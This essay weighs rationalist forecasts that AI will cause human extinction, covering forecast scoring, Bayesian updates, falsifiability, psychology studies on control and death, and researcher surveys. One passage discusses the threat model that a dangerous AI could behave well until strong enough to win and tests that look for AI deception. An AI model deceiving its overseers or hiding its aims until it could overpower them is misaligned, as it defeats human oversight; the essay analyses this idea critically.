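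Two months later, Yudkowsky published his reasons for the forecast in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Christiano treated it as an argument and replied with a list of the points on which he agreed and disagreed. Yudkowsky has not withdrawn the forecast, but his advice has changed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, asks governments to stop developing superhuman AI, which makes sense only if humanity still has a chance.

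### Forecasts that somebody scores

Other rationalists are much keener to check how accurate their predictions are. Many use Metaculus, where people post probabilities on public questions, or Manifold, where they bet play money. Alexander published lists of predictions for years and graded himself on them.

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A person who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so ten such forecasts, eight of which come true, average 0.16. Somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Confident errors raise the score sharply, and reinterpreting a forecast afterwards cannot improve it.

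Yudkowsky is an exception. In the 2021 dialogue he called naming particular years "cognitively harmful", and he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. He may be right about his own mind, but this makes his predictions hard to score. In 2023 he came closer to a checkable statement. He said that AI able to threaten humanity might be three or fifteen years away, and that he could hardly imagine it taking fifty without some enormous disaster first.

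The most detailed scored forecast from the community's circle is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that Alexander helped write. It describes companies automating programming and then reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against its first year. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. It also predicted annualised revenue of 18 billion dollars for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about 20 billion. Overall, they found that their quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%.

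They also applied this slower pace to the forecast. The end of 2027 was about 33 months away when they published the forecast, and at 65% of the predicted pace, that much progress would take about 51 months. That would move superintelligence to the middle of 2029, and they moved it to 2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. They graded themselves and chose how to combine the measures, and other ways of combining them would have given 75% or 84%. But they published the shortfall and disclosed an error in one of their original graphs, which a prophet would be unlikely to do.

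Critics object that changing the predicted date protects the underlying belief. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, argues that people who admit to being wrong "only about the timeline" still assume that superintelligence is inevitable. It follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can predict discoveries that depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

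The objection is sound against anyone who postpones a predicted date without losing any confidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2030, 30% that it arrives in the following ten years, and 20% that it comes later or never. If 2030 passes without it, the forecaster has to scale the remaining 50% up to 100%, which doubles "later or never" from 20% to 40%. Each delay should therefore weaken the belief. One LessWrong commenter, in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, accepts a loss of this kind. If language models turn out not to be the superintelligence Yudkowsky warned about, the commenter thinks the movement will deserve to lose credibility for crying wolf, even if the danger is real and comes later.

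So far the delays have been small compared with how much forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a well-known effective altruist, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. That was more than most forecasters expected, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world politics, underestimated progress the most. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd points to an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

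Todd estimates that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. People who dismissed it as science fiction in 2025 were much less accurate. Todd also found that most forecasters, including himself, were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard of more high-profile predictions, listed five as settled by August 2026, and only the one about the mathematics gold medal had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. Five predictions are too few for a success rate, and a site that collects the most high-profile claims will collect many bad ones. This record is compatible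 with the earlier result, since AI can beat most expectations and still miss the deadlines set by its most excited promoters.

### Why fast progress does not confirm extinction

Rationalists can fairly claim that they took powerful AI seriously when most people did not. This does not show that they are probably right about extinction too. Company leaders also expected rapid progress, and Todd found them only slightly too optimistic about its pace, yet many of them think powerful AI will go well.

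Bayes' theorem shows how much the progress should count. Suppose someone begins with a 40% chance that AI stalls, a 40% chance that it becomes very powerful and is safe, and a 20% chance that it becomes very powerful and kills everyone. Progress as fast as that of the past 18 months would have had a 30% chance if AI were going to stall, and a 90% chance otherwise. After seeing it, this person should put the chance of a stall at about 18%, of safe, powerful AI at 55%, and of extinction at 27%. The estimate for extinction rises because powerful AI now looks more likely, but safe, powerful AI is still twice as likely as extinction. To change that ratio, the person needs evidence about whether people can control such systems.

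The doom argument is hardest to test against the behaviour of today's AI systems. It implies that a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win, so good behaviour today proves little. Yet members often treat bad behaviour as a warning. Yudkowsky himself explained in the Sequences that if seeing something would raise a probability, then looking for it and not seeing it must lower the probability. Members who count bad behaviour as evidence of danger must therefore count its absence as at least some evidence against it.

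For example, suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is on a dangerous path. They expect a test to reveal deception 90% of the time if it is, and 60% of the time if it isn't. Finding deception should raise their estimate to 60%, and finding none should lower it to 20%. A member who would call the first result alarming and the second meaningless is treating the forecast as a prophecy. Anyone can avoid this by writing down before the test what their estimate would be after each result.

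### Can anything refute the argument?

Sigal Samuel (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Vox in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She compared the debate to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. She found the book compelling, then found the case that AI is a normal technology compelling too, but could not hold both views at once. She concluded that each is a worldview, in which assumptions, evidence and values support one another so closely that a reader can easily miss a faulty part. Soares did little to reassure her, putting the odds of extinction above 95% and objecting even to the word "risk" because people in a car heading for a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk".

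A claim can be part of a worldview and still be refutable, but other critics say the book's claims are not. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a November 2025 essay by the founders of a company that wants to automate work, argues that the book offers parables instead of a theory that data could prove false. The founders have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the complaint about parables is fair, since nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is itself a story. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review, finds that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat the case Yudkowsky made between 2005 and 2008. This could mean that he was right early, or that little of what has happened since was able to change his mind.

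Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some events are easy to predict even when nobody can predict how or when they will happen. A beginner playing chess against a champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will lose the game. As the reviewer for Lawfare noticed, they therefore spend little time on how soon such an AI might appear but are still confident about the outcome.

The reply is correct about forecasting in general, and it shows why Yudkowsky and Soares need not describe exactly how an AI would kill people. It does less to justify their level of confidence. People know that champions beat beginners because they have watched it happen thousands of times, and they know that the champion is trying to win. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and the main dispute is whether one would act against humanity at all. According to UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling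 us* (2025), Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone below 25% and calls himself a "boring moderate". Part of the disagreement is that Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could go from harmless to deadly within hours, leaving no time to learn from a first mistake.

Their central claim would be refuted if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and people survived. Survival has a 0.5% chance on Yudkowsky's figure and at least a 75% chance on Alexander's, so it would favour Alexander's by at least 150 to 1. But if the claim is true, the test would leave nobody alive to record the result, so people who take the claim seriously would not want to run it.

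Believers could also avoid the test by saying, after years of living safely with very capable machines, that none of the machines was a real superintelligence. At present they would be right, since the book is about an AI smarter than all of humanity together, and a system that solves famous mathematical problems isn't necessarily that. They could rule out this defense by naming in advance the abilities that would count as superintelligence.

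If governments banned the work and everyone lived, the book's claim would still be untested. The claim begins with "if anyone builds it", so survival under a ban would show only that nobody had built it. Some members might still say that their campaign had saved the world, much as Dorothy Martin said that her group's light had stopped the flood. They would have a better case than she did, because it is obvious how a ban on building a machine could prevent whatever the machine would have done.

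## Whether a need for control produces such beliefs, and whether they relieve it

If the forecast of extinction is wrong, the coping claim might explain why careful people make it. The claim has two parts. A feeling of having no control makes people more likely to adopt certain beliefs, and holding those beliefs then makes them feel better. Either part could be true without the other, since people might adopt a belief out of a need for control and get no relief from it, or find comfort in a belief they adopted because of a good argument. Psychologists have tested both parts on the general public, mostly with beliefs about God, conspiracies and the paranormal.

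### Loss of control and belief in God

According to compensatory control theory, people dislike the thought that events are random. They would rather control their own lives, but when they can't, it helps to believe that somebody or something else is in charge. The best-known evidence comes from *God and the Government* (2008), by the psychologist Aaron Kay and his colleagues. Half the participants recalled a good event from the past few months that they had totally controlled, and the other half recalled one they had no control over. The researchers asked only for good memories to keep bad moods from affecting the result. Participants then rated how likely it was that God, or some other nonhuman being, controlled events in the universe.

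Those who had recalled a lack of control gave higher ratings when the questions presented God as a controller, but not when they presented God as a creator. This suggests that participants wanted someone in charge and were not just turning to religion for comfort. In data from 67 countries, Kay and colleagues also found that a weaker sense of personal control went with more support for government control.

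The experiment on God had only nine people in each group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* that such a small experiment had a 12 to 17% chance of detecting an effect as large as later research suggested. An experiment that small detects such an effect mainly when chance exaggerates it, so its result is a poor guide to the effect's true size.

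Even if the theory is right, it is hard to say what it predicts about rationalists. Kay's participants turned to a God with a plan, whereas Yudkowsky expects an uncontrollable machine to kill everyone. Supporters of the theory have since broadened it. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, a study from New Zealand, notes that people may also exaggerate the influence of their enemies to make up for a loss of control. Others may prefer any account that makes the world look orderly, such as one in which evolution follows a predictable course. A tidy argument that leads from intelligence to extinction could meet that need, but so could an equally tidy argument that technology always makes life better. The broad theory might therefore explain why someone wants a clear story about AI, but not why they would choose one in which everybody dies.

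### Seeing patterns in noise

Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, argued that people who lack control look for order and find it even where there is none. In one of their six experiments, participants tried to identify a concept, and some got random feedback, so nothing they did could improve their results. Everyone then looked at grainy pictures, 12 of which contained no hidden image. Those who had received random feedback saw something in an average of about 5.2 of the 12, compared with 3.5 for the rest.

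Another experiment tested whether fear alone could explain such results. All the participants recalled a threatening situation, but only some recalled one they had been unable to control. Those who had lacked control were more inclined to see a conspiracy behind an ambiguous event, and saw more images in random dots. In a third experiment, participants read 24 statements about two companies. Those who had first read that the stock market was volatile remembered five negative statements about the company with less news, though there were only four. Those who had read that the market was stable remembered the number almost exactly.

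The last experiment is the most relevant to relief. After recalling a lack of control, participants who filled in a questionnaire about a value important to them saw images in about 3.2 of the empty pictures, while those who answered questions about an unimportant value saw them in 5.4. This suggests that people who feel secure about what they value have less need to find patterns. It resembles the experience of the reader of "Here's the exit" who brooded less about AI after becoming more secure in other parts of life.

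These experiments were also small, with roughly 25 to 50 people in each. Their p-values are another reason for doubt. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect, and psychologists usually count anything below 0.05 as a success. Nearly all the main results fall between 0.02 and 0.05, and the value for the first set of grainy pictures is 0.09. Experiments that reliably detect a real effect should also produce many much smaller values. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged the small samples but argued that only a large effect could have reached significance in them. This is little reassurance, because chance also produces large differences more easily in small samples.

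### The attempts to repeat the experiments

*Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven experiments meant to produce similar effects. Making people feel a loss of control did not increase magical thinking, belief in conspiracies, belief in the paranormal, or the tendency to sense a living agent where there is none.

Van Elk and Lodder also reanalysed an earlier review of 55 studies, which had found an average correlation of 0.24 between threats to control and the search for order. They found strong evidence that successful experiments were more likely to be published. After they corrected for this, the correlation fell to about 0.19, which means that loss of control accounts for about 3.5% of the differences between participants in their search for order. Even taken at face value, the published research shows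 an effect too small to explain most of what anybody believes.

Hoogeveen's team, which included Kay, repeated his experiment on God almost exactly, with 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. Reviewers agreed to the hypotheses and analysis before the team collected any data, so nobody could change the plan afterwards to get a better result. Dutch participants who recalled a lack of control rated a controlling God slightly lower than the others did, at 2.55 out of 7 against 2.76. Americans rated it slightly higher, at 3.37 against 3.20. Across both countries, the results were about 12 times as likely if the task had no effect as if it had the predicted one.

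A reader who was 80% sure that this task strengthens belief in God should now, by Bayes' theorem, be about 25% sure. The odds were four to one in favour, and dividing them by 12 gives one to three.

The result is weaker evidence against the theory itself, because the task didn't change how much control people felt they had over their lives. If they never felt a loss of control, they had nothing to compensate for. They did recall the right kinds of events, but one person in the no-control group wrote about a neighbour who had quietly paid for dinner, which few people would find threatening.

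Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, found a wider problem with such memory tasks. They analysed more than a thousand memories from existing studies, then ran a new experiment with 506 people. Memories of having control and memories of lacking it also differed in how emotional they were and in what part of life they concerned. The task sometimes changed people's general sense of control, but it also changed other things, so when an experiment finds an effect, the change in sense of control might not be the cause.

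Many studies have found that people who feel less control in daily life are more likely to hold such beliefs. In six online studies, reported in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020) found that a loss of control had no effect on belief in conspiracies, but people with a weaker sense of control believed in them more. Hoogeveen found a similar but small link with belief in a controlling God among American participants, and none among Dutch participants.

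Such a link could exist because people with little control adopt the beliefs, or because the beliefs make people feel less in control. Someone who believes that God or a secret committee decides everything should conclude that they have little control themselves, and so should a rationalist who becomes convinced that a superintelligence will soon overpower humanity. If a survey found that members with a higher p(doom) felt less in control of their lives, critics would probably take it as support for the coping claim, although the forecast alone could produce that result.

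Only a few experiments have tested whether a belief restores a sense of control. In one from *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* (Greenaway, Louis and Hornsey, 2013), participants read either that people can see the future or that they can't. Those who read that people can felt more in control afterwards, with an average score of 5.37, compared with 4.75 for the others. This is the closest experimental test of whether forecasts are comforting, but it had only 53 participants and a p-value of 0.046. Participants also read only that someone could know the future, and people who believe that can still prepare for it. A forecast that everyone will die whatever they do might well have the opposite effect.

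### Reminders of death

Supporters of terror management theory think people hold off their fear of death by attaching themselves to something that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion, and so defend it more strongly when reminded of death. In a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, American participants imagined either their own death or watching television. They then judged two essay writers, one who argued for the United States and one who argued against it. Those who had imagined dying more strongly preferred the patriotic writer.

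Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated this experiment with 2,220 people at 21 American laboratories. To test whether advice from the original researchers makes a replication more likely to succeed, they chose a finding they expected to hold up. Some laboratories followed a procedure developed with those researchers, and the others designed their own. Neither group found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with plausible values from slightly below zero to 0.17. If 0.07 were the true figure, there would be about a 52% chance that a random person who had imagined dying would favour the patriotic writer more than a random person who had imagined watching television. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

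Supporters of the theory objected that the original plan had required at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory, and they found an effect when they counted only the laboratories that met this standard. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues therefore tried 45 combinations of rules for which people and laboratories to include. Most of the results were evidence against the effect, so the disagreement over the plan matters less than it first appears. A better objection is that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election. One of the original researchers said they would not have run a study about patriotism then. In their own account of the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) accept that the effect might appear in other political conditions but say that someone needs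 to demonstrate it.

Other work also counts against the theory. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reported more failed replications. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 results on a related prediction, that people reminded of death follow whatever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis reduced it to between minus 0.36 and 0.15.

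The theory's one recent success concerns only its first step. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered replication report study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, tested 3,447 people at 22 laboratories and confirmed that researchers can bring thoughts of death to people's minds. Other teams have struggled to reproduce the later step, in which thinking about death leads people to defend their worldview.

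If terror management theory were true, rationalists who read about extinction every day should defend their movement fiercely, because they think about death far more than participants in laboratory experiments do. The theory would still not explain well why they expect extinction, since extinction leaves no nation, religion or movement to outlast anyone. It fits the older transhumanist hope of a future among the galaxies much better.

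### Who expects the world to end

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, two groups of Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third believed that the world would end in their lifetime. "The end of the world" could mean anything from human extinction to the arrival of a utopia, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of Americans share Yudkowsky's forecast. But it gives some reason to doubt that expecting the end of the world needs a special explanation. The belief is common enough that it could arise in a Berkeley scene whose members aren't unusually anxious.

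UBC Psychology's news release *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a survey that measured how soon people expect the end of the world, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural power will, how much influence they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw global risks as more serious and supported more extreme action against them. Those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support prevention.

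The first pattern describes rationalists who want governments to ban superintelligence, and it shows how much they differ from a religious group waiting for a prophecy to come true. But they are also unusual among people without a religion. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that nonreligious participants generally felt the end was further away than religious participants did. A psychological explanation of rationalists should therefore account for what makes them differ from other atheists, and the arguments they have read are an obvious candidate.

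Billet does think such beliefs can be comforting. He told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe their own actions matter and expect a utopia afterwards. He said this in an interview, and the survey could not show whether people's views had made them calmer because it asked about those views at only one point in time. His account does narrow the coping claim, since such beliefs should comfort a rationalist who has a part to play and still thinks humanity may reach the stars, but not one with a p(doom) of 99.5% and no way to help.

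Most research on anxiety about AI concerns fears other than that it will kill everyone. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* draws on a survey of 3,270 German adults in January 2025. The average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, below the midpoint of 84. Women, older people, retired people and people with little education were the most anxious. LessWrong's users are mostly young men with technical jobs, so in these respects they resemble the least anxious Germans. But the scale measures fear of how AI will change a person's own life, and someone who is comfortable using AI at work may still expect it to kill everyone.

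*Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a 2026 psychiatric review, includes fear for human survival as one of its five categories of AI anxiety. It suggests that catastrophic thinking, difficulty tolerating uncertainty, and warnings from prominent experts may make this fear worse. In this account, the belief that AI is dangerous comes before the distress, which is the order most members describe. Catastrophic thinking could also make someone more likely to accept the argument that AI is dangerous, but the review doesn't test this.

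None of these studies sampled rationalists. Billet's team chose participants by religion, the German researchers sought a cross-section of the population, and the experiments on control and death used students or the general public. Applying their results to LessWrong means assuming that people who have spent years studying their own biases respond to a loss of control as other people do. Nobody has tested that assumption, though it may be right, since knowing about a bias often does little to remove it.

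### What a high rate of anxiety would show

LessWrong's users, Alexander's readers and effective altruists all take part in surveys of their own communities. If critics used these surveys to compare members' rates of anxiety disorders or depression with those of the general public, the comparison would prove much less than it seems to.

Measured rates of anxiety disorders depend heavily on the wording of the question. Asking whether a doctor has ever diagnosed a disorder covers a person's whole life, while a standard screening questionnaire covers the past two weeks. Other questions also count people who suspect they have a disorder but have never seen a doctor about it. If a survey uses one of these questions and the national figure is based on another, two identical groups can appear very different.

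Smaller surveys also give less precise estimates. If 25% of the 279 people in LessWrong's 2024 survey had reported a disorder, the margin of error would have been about five percentage points either way, even with a random sample. With the 5,975 people in Alexander's 2025 survey, it would have been about one point. But neither survey used a random sample, nor did the poll under Valentine's post, and adding more volunteers doesn't correct for differences between people who volunteer and people who don't.

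Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good survey found an anxiety disorder in 25% of members and 15% of a comparison group. That difference could have arisen in at least five ways.

The first possibility is that anxious people are more likely to join. Suppose 10,000 people come across LessWrong, and 1,500 of them have an anxiety disorder. If 19% of the anxious people stay but only 10% of the others do, the community gains 285 anxious members and 850 others. About 25% of its members would then be anxious, even though membership hasn't changed how anybody feels.

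In the second scenario, membership makes people anxious. A thousand people join, and 150 of them have a disorder, the same share as in the comparison group. Over the next few years, 12% of the remaining 850 develop one, perhaps because they come to believe that AI will kill their children. That adds 102 people and brings the share with a disorder to about 25%.

The coping claim requires the third history, in which 400 of a thousand people who join have an anxiety disorder and 150 recover because the community's methods or its mission help them. The other 250 are still anxious, so the survey again finds a rate of 25%. Someone who saw only that figure might accuse the community of making people ill, even though it had helped more than a third of its anxious members.

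In the fourth case, the two groups differ only in age. Suppose 30% of people under 35 and 10% of older people have an anxiety disorder, whether or not they read LessWrong. If three quarters of members are under 35, 25% of members will have a disorder. If only a quarter of the comparison group is under 35, its rate will be 15%. Sex would probably have the opposite effect, since most members are men and men report anxiety disorders less often than women. A comparison with the whole population could therefore hide a real difference as easily as create a false one.

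In the fifth history, perhaps 30% of both groups have a disorder, but doctors have diagnosed five sixths of the affected members and only half of the affected people in the comparison group. The reported rates would then be 25% and 15%. A higher rate of diagnosis is quite plausible among people who have good health insurance through a technology company and read a psychiatrist's blog.

The best comparison group would be people of the same age, sex, country and occupation who answered the same questions. Alexander's readers could provide one fairly easily, because many of them don't consider themselves rationalists. Comparing those who do with those who don't would remove the problem of wording and much of the problem of age and diagnosis. It still wouldn't distinguish between the first three histories, which differ in whether people were anxious before they joined and what happened to them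 afterwards. First-hand reports of breakdowns, including those around MIRI and CFAR, can show how badly things may go for one person, but they don't give a rate either.

### Following newcomers

To separate these histories, researchers would have to recruit people before most of them had formed a firm view of AI risk. They could invite everyone who registers on LessWrong or applies for an introductory course on AI safety. Participants would report their p(doom), anxiety and sense of control every three months. Three years would be a sensible length, as in the New Zealand study of conspiracy beliefs, because some members say that their fear took a year or more to settle.

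The researchers would also have to keep questioning people who lost interest. Otherwise, a community that drove away its most anxious members would appear to make people less anxious. The researchers would also need a comparison group of newcomers to something else, such as a climate campaign or a demanding online programming course. People often look for a new community when they feel unusually bad, and most people who feel unusually bad improve somewhat whatever they do. Without the comparison, LessWrong would get credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway.

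If anxious people are more likely to join, newcomers will already have a higher rate of anxiety than the comparison group when they register. If membership causes anxiety, their rate will rise more than the comparison group's. If it relieves anxiety, people who arrive anxious will improve more than equally anxious people who joined something else. Detecting a difference between rates of 15% and 25% would take about 250 people in each group, so a study likely to lose half its participants should begin with about 500 in each.

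When an introductory course has more applicants than places, its organisers could test more clearly whether it affects anxiety by choosing at random who starts now and who starts in six months. The two groups would differ at first only by chance, so any later difference in their anxiety would come from the course. Six months is long enough to show whether hearing the argument about AI frightens or calms people, but too short to show the effects of years in the community.

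### The four kinds of relief

There is some indirect support for the idea that the method is calming. Whitson and Galinsky cite older research in which people showed less physical stress when they believed they could control how long a painful shock lasted, and patients were less anxious after learning the details of a painful medical procedure. Putting a probability on a fear might help for similar reasons. But those people had some control, or at least expected the ordeal to end, and someone estimating the chance of extinction may have neither. Nobody has tested whether estimating a risk calms rationalists, or whether it calms them more than an ordinary activity such as walking.

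The case that certainty brings relief is weaker. The experiment on precognition supports it slightly, and the psychiatric review's point about people who can't tolerate uncertainty makes it plausible for some. But attempts to show that a loss of control drives people towards orderly beliefs have mostly failed, and the best-documented shift towards certainty in the community, after Yudkowsky's post of April 2022, left many readers frightened. Anyone who looks for motives behind belief in doom should also look for them behind disbelief, since a worried person can take comfort in reasons why today's AI will soon stop improving, and lose that comfort when it doesn't.

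Displacement has hardly been tested, because the experiments create a brief, mild loss of control, whereas Valentine described pain that people had carried for years. Their failure is therefore little evidence against his explanation. The link between a weak sense of control and unusual beliefs fits that explanation, but a frightening belief would also produce the link without any older pain. Displacement probably happens to some members, given Valentine's own account and those of readers who recognised themselves in it. The number is unknown, and finding it would require a study that measured distress before people encountered the argument.

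Campaigners for a pause in AI development sometimes say they became less anxious about the end of the world once they started handing out leaflets or meeting politicians. This fits Billet's remark that having a part to play helps people bear a threat. Their stories aren't evidence that they started believing in the threat to get this relief, since most had been frightened for some time before they found anything to do.

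## Whether a psychological explanation would count against the beliefs

The experiments on control give little reason to think the coping claim is true. But suppose a careful study of newcomers found that many rationalists expect extinction partly because expecting it relieves their anxiety. Critics would be wrong to stop worrying about AI because of this finding, since the danger depends on what the machines do. The finding would still matter to anyone who can't check the argument about AI and has to decide how far to trust the people who make it.

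### Explaining a belief before refuting it

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said the idea that benzene is a ring came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of ideas about chemistry, but chemists know from experiments that benzene is a ring.

C. S. Lewis described a common form of the fallacy in the 1940s and called it Bulverism. He invented a boy named Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never has to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain what led to their mistake.

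Lewis thought people should show that someone is wrong before explaining what led them to the mistake. If a man works out that he has a large balance at the bank, others have to check his sums, not study his wishes, to find out whether this is wishful thinking. His wishes matter only if the sums are wrong, in which case they may explain the mistake.

Watkins comes close to Bulverism by explaining why Yudkowsky believes his forecast without addressing whether the forecast is wrong. Valentine is more careful and allows that the danger might be real.

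Lewis's rule works well for a bank balance because anyone can check the sums in a few minutes. The argument that AI will kill everyone is much harder to check, and experts who have spent years on it still disagree. Someone who can't check it themselves would reasonably want to know whether the people making it have a strong psychological need to believe it.

### When an explanation does undermine a belief

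Debunking arguments are more careful than Bulver's method. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. A woman who learns that her belief came from this pill should stop being sure of it until she has looked it up. The discovery takes away her reason for holding the belief, even though the belief is true.

Someone making a debunking argument has to show what caused a belief and that this cause is unconnected to whether the belief is true. The second part is usually harder. It requires that the person would hold the belief even if it were false. The woman who took the pill would believe in Napoleon's defeat even if he had won. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain also has a belief with a cause, which a scientist could trace through the eyes and the brain. But they would not have believed it was raining on a dry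 day, so the explanation doesn't debunk their belief.

A motive can also lead people to a subject without determining what they conclude about it. A woman whose mother died of cancer may become a cancer researcher out of grief. Her grief explains why she has views about tumours at all, but the results of her experiments depend on how tumours work. Similarly, fear may explain why a teenager reads about AI risk on LessWrong. The fear counts against the teenager's belief only to the extent that it would have made a bad argument as convincing as a good one.

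Some of the kinds of relief that critics describe would count against the beliefs much more than others. If people find relief in the method of reasoning, that doesn't count against their estimates, because a low estimate would bring the same relief as a high one. If they find relief in certainty, that would cast doubt on a p(doom) of 99.5%, and equally on complete confidence that AI is safe, but not on a p(doom) of 20%. If they rely on having a mission, they would be slow to accept that the danger is tiny, and perhaps also that nothing can be done about it.

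Displacement comes closest to meeting the condition. If the dread came first, as Valentine thinks, a person caught in the loop might have feared AI even if it were harmless. But if dread tends to attach to things that already look dangerous, even a displaced fear has some connection with the evidence, though a weak one.

### How much a motive weakens testimony

A motive rarely cuts a belief off from the facts completely, as a pill that caused the belief would, but it can weaken a group's testimony. Bayes' theorem shows by how much. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that a warning is true, then learns that an anxious group believes it. Because the belief relieves them, the group's members would accept such a warning 60% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 such warnings, 100 would be true, and the group would believe 60 of those along with 450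 of the 900 false ones. The chance that a warning they believe is true is therefore 60 in 510, or about 12%, which is only slightly higher than the original 10%.

Now suppose that a detached group, which gets nothing from the belief, would accept a warning 40% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. It would believe 40 of the 100 true warnings and 90 of the 900 false ones, so its belief raises the chance that a warning is true from 10% to 40 in 130, or about 31%. The detached group misses more true warnings than the anxious group does, but its belief is much stronger evidence because it seldom accepts false ones.

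A motive such as anxiety can make the group's belief worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the warning less likely than it was at the start. If the anxious group would be equally likely to believe the warning whether or not it was true, an estimate that started at 10% should stay there. Lowering it to 1% because the believers are anxious would be the genetic fallacy. But someone who had raised their estimate to 31% because they trusted the group to be detached should lower it to about 12% if the anxious group's belief is still weak evidence.

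Real groups are mixed, so suppose that a fifth of the detached group were caught in Valentine's loop and would believe the warning whether or not it was true, while the rest were as careful as before. A member chosen at random would then believe it 52% of the time if it were true and 28% of the time if it were false. Because an outsider can't tell which members are in the loop, that member's belief would raise the estimated probability that the warning is true only to about 17%. The number of people in the loop, which is unknown, therefore matters even if they are a minority.

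These calculations apply only to someone relying on the group's word. A reader who has studied the argument, or the results of tests on AI systems, has evidence that does not depend on the group's feelings.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

If the rationalists' testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, outsiders' opinions matter more. In the most widely quoted survey, from 2023, Katja Grace, a longtime LessWrong contributor, and her colleagues at AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers. One question was about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from future AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the 1,321 people who answered it. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, a gap that arises when a minority gives very high figures.

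According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers. Only about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from a doomer's point of view. If others who found the idea of an AI apocalypse silly also declined, the survey made the field look more worried than it was. In the most extreme case, if everyone who didn't take part would have answered below 5%, about 7% of the invited researchers would be at 5% or above, instead of half. Nothing suggests that the bias was nearly that large, but the survey can't rule out a substantial one.

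The wording of the questions also matters. "Disempowerment" would include a future in which machines run everything and people live comfortably, so a researcher could give it a high probability without expecting anyone to die. The survey asked about very bad outcomes in several ways, and between 38% and 51% of researchers gave them at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

Researchers at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes their answers as "a very different story" from the one about extinction. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation.

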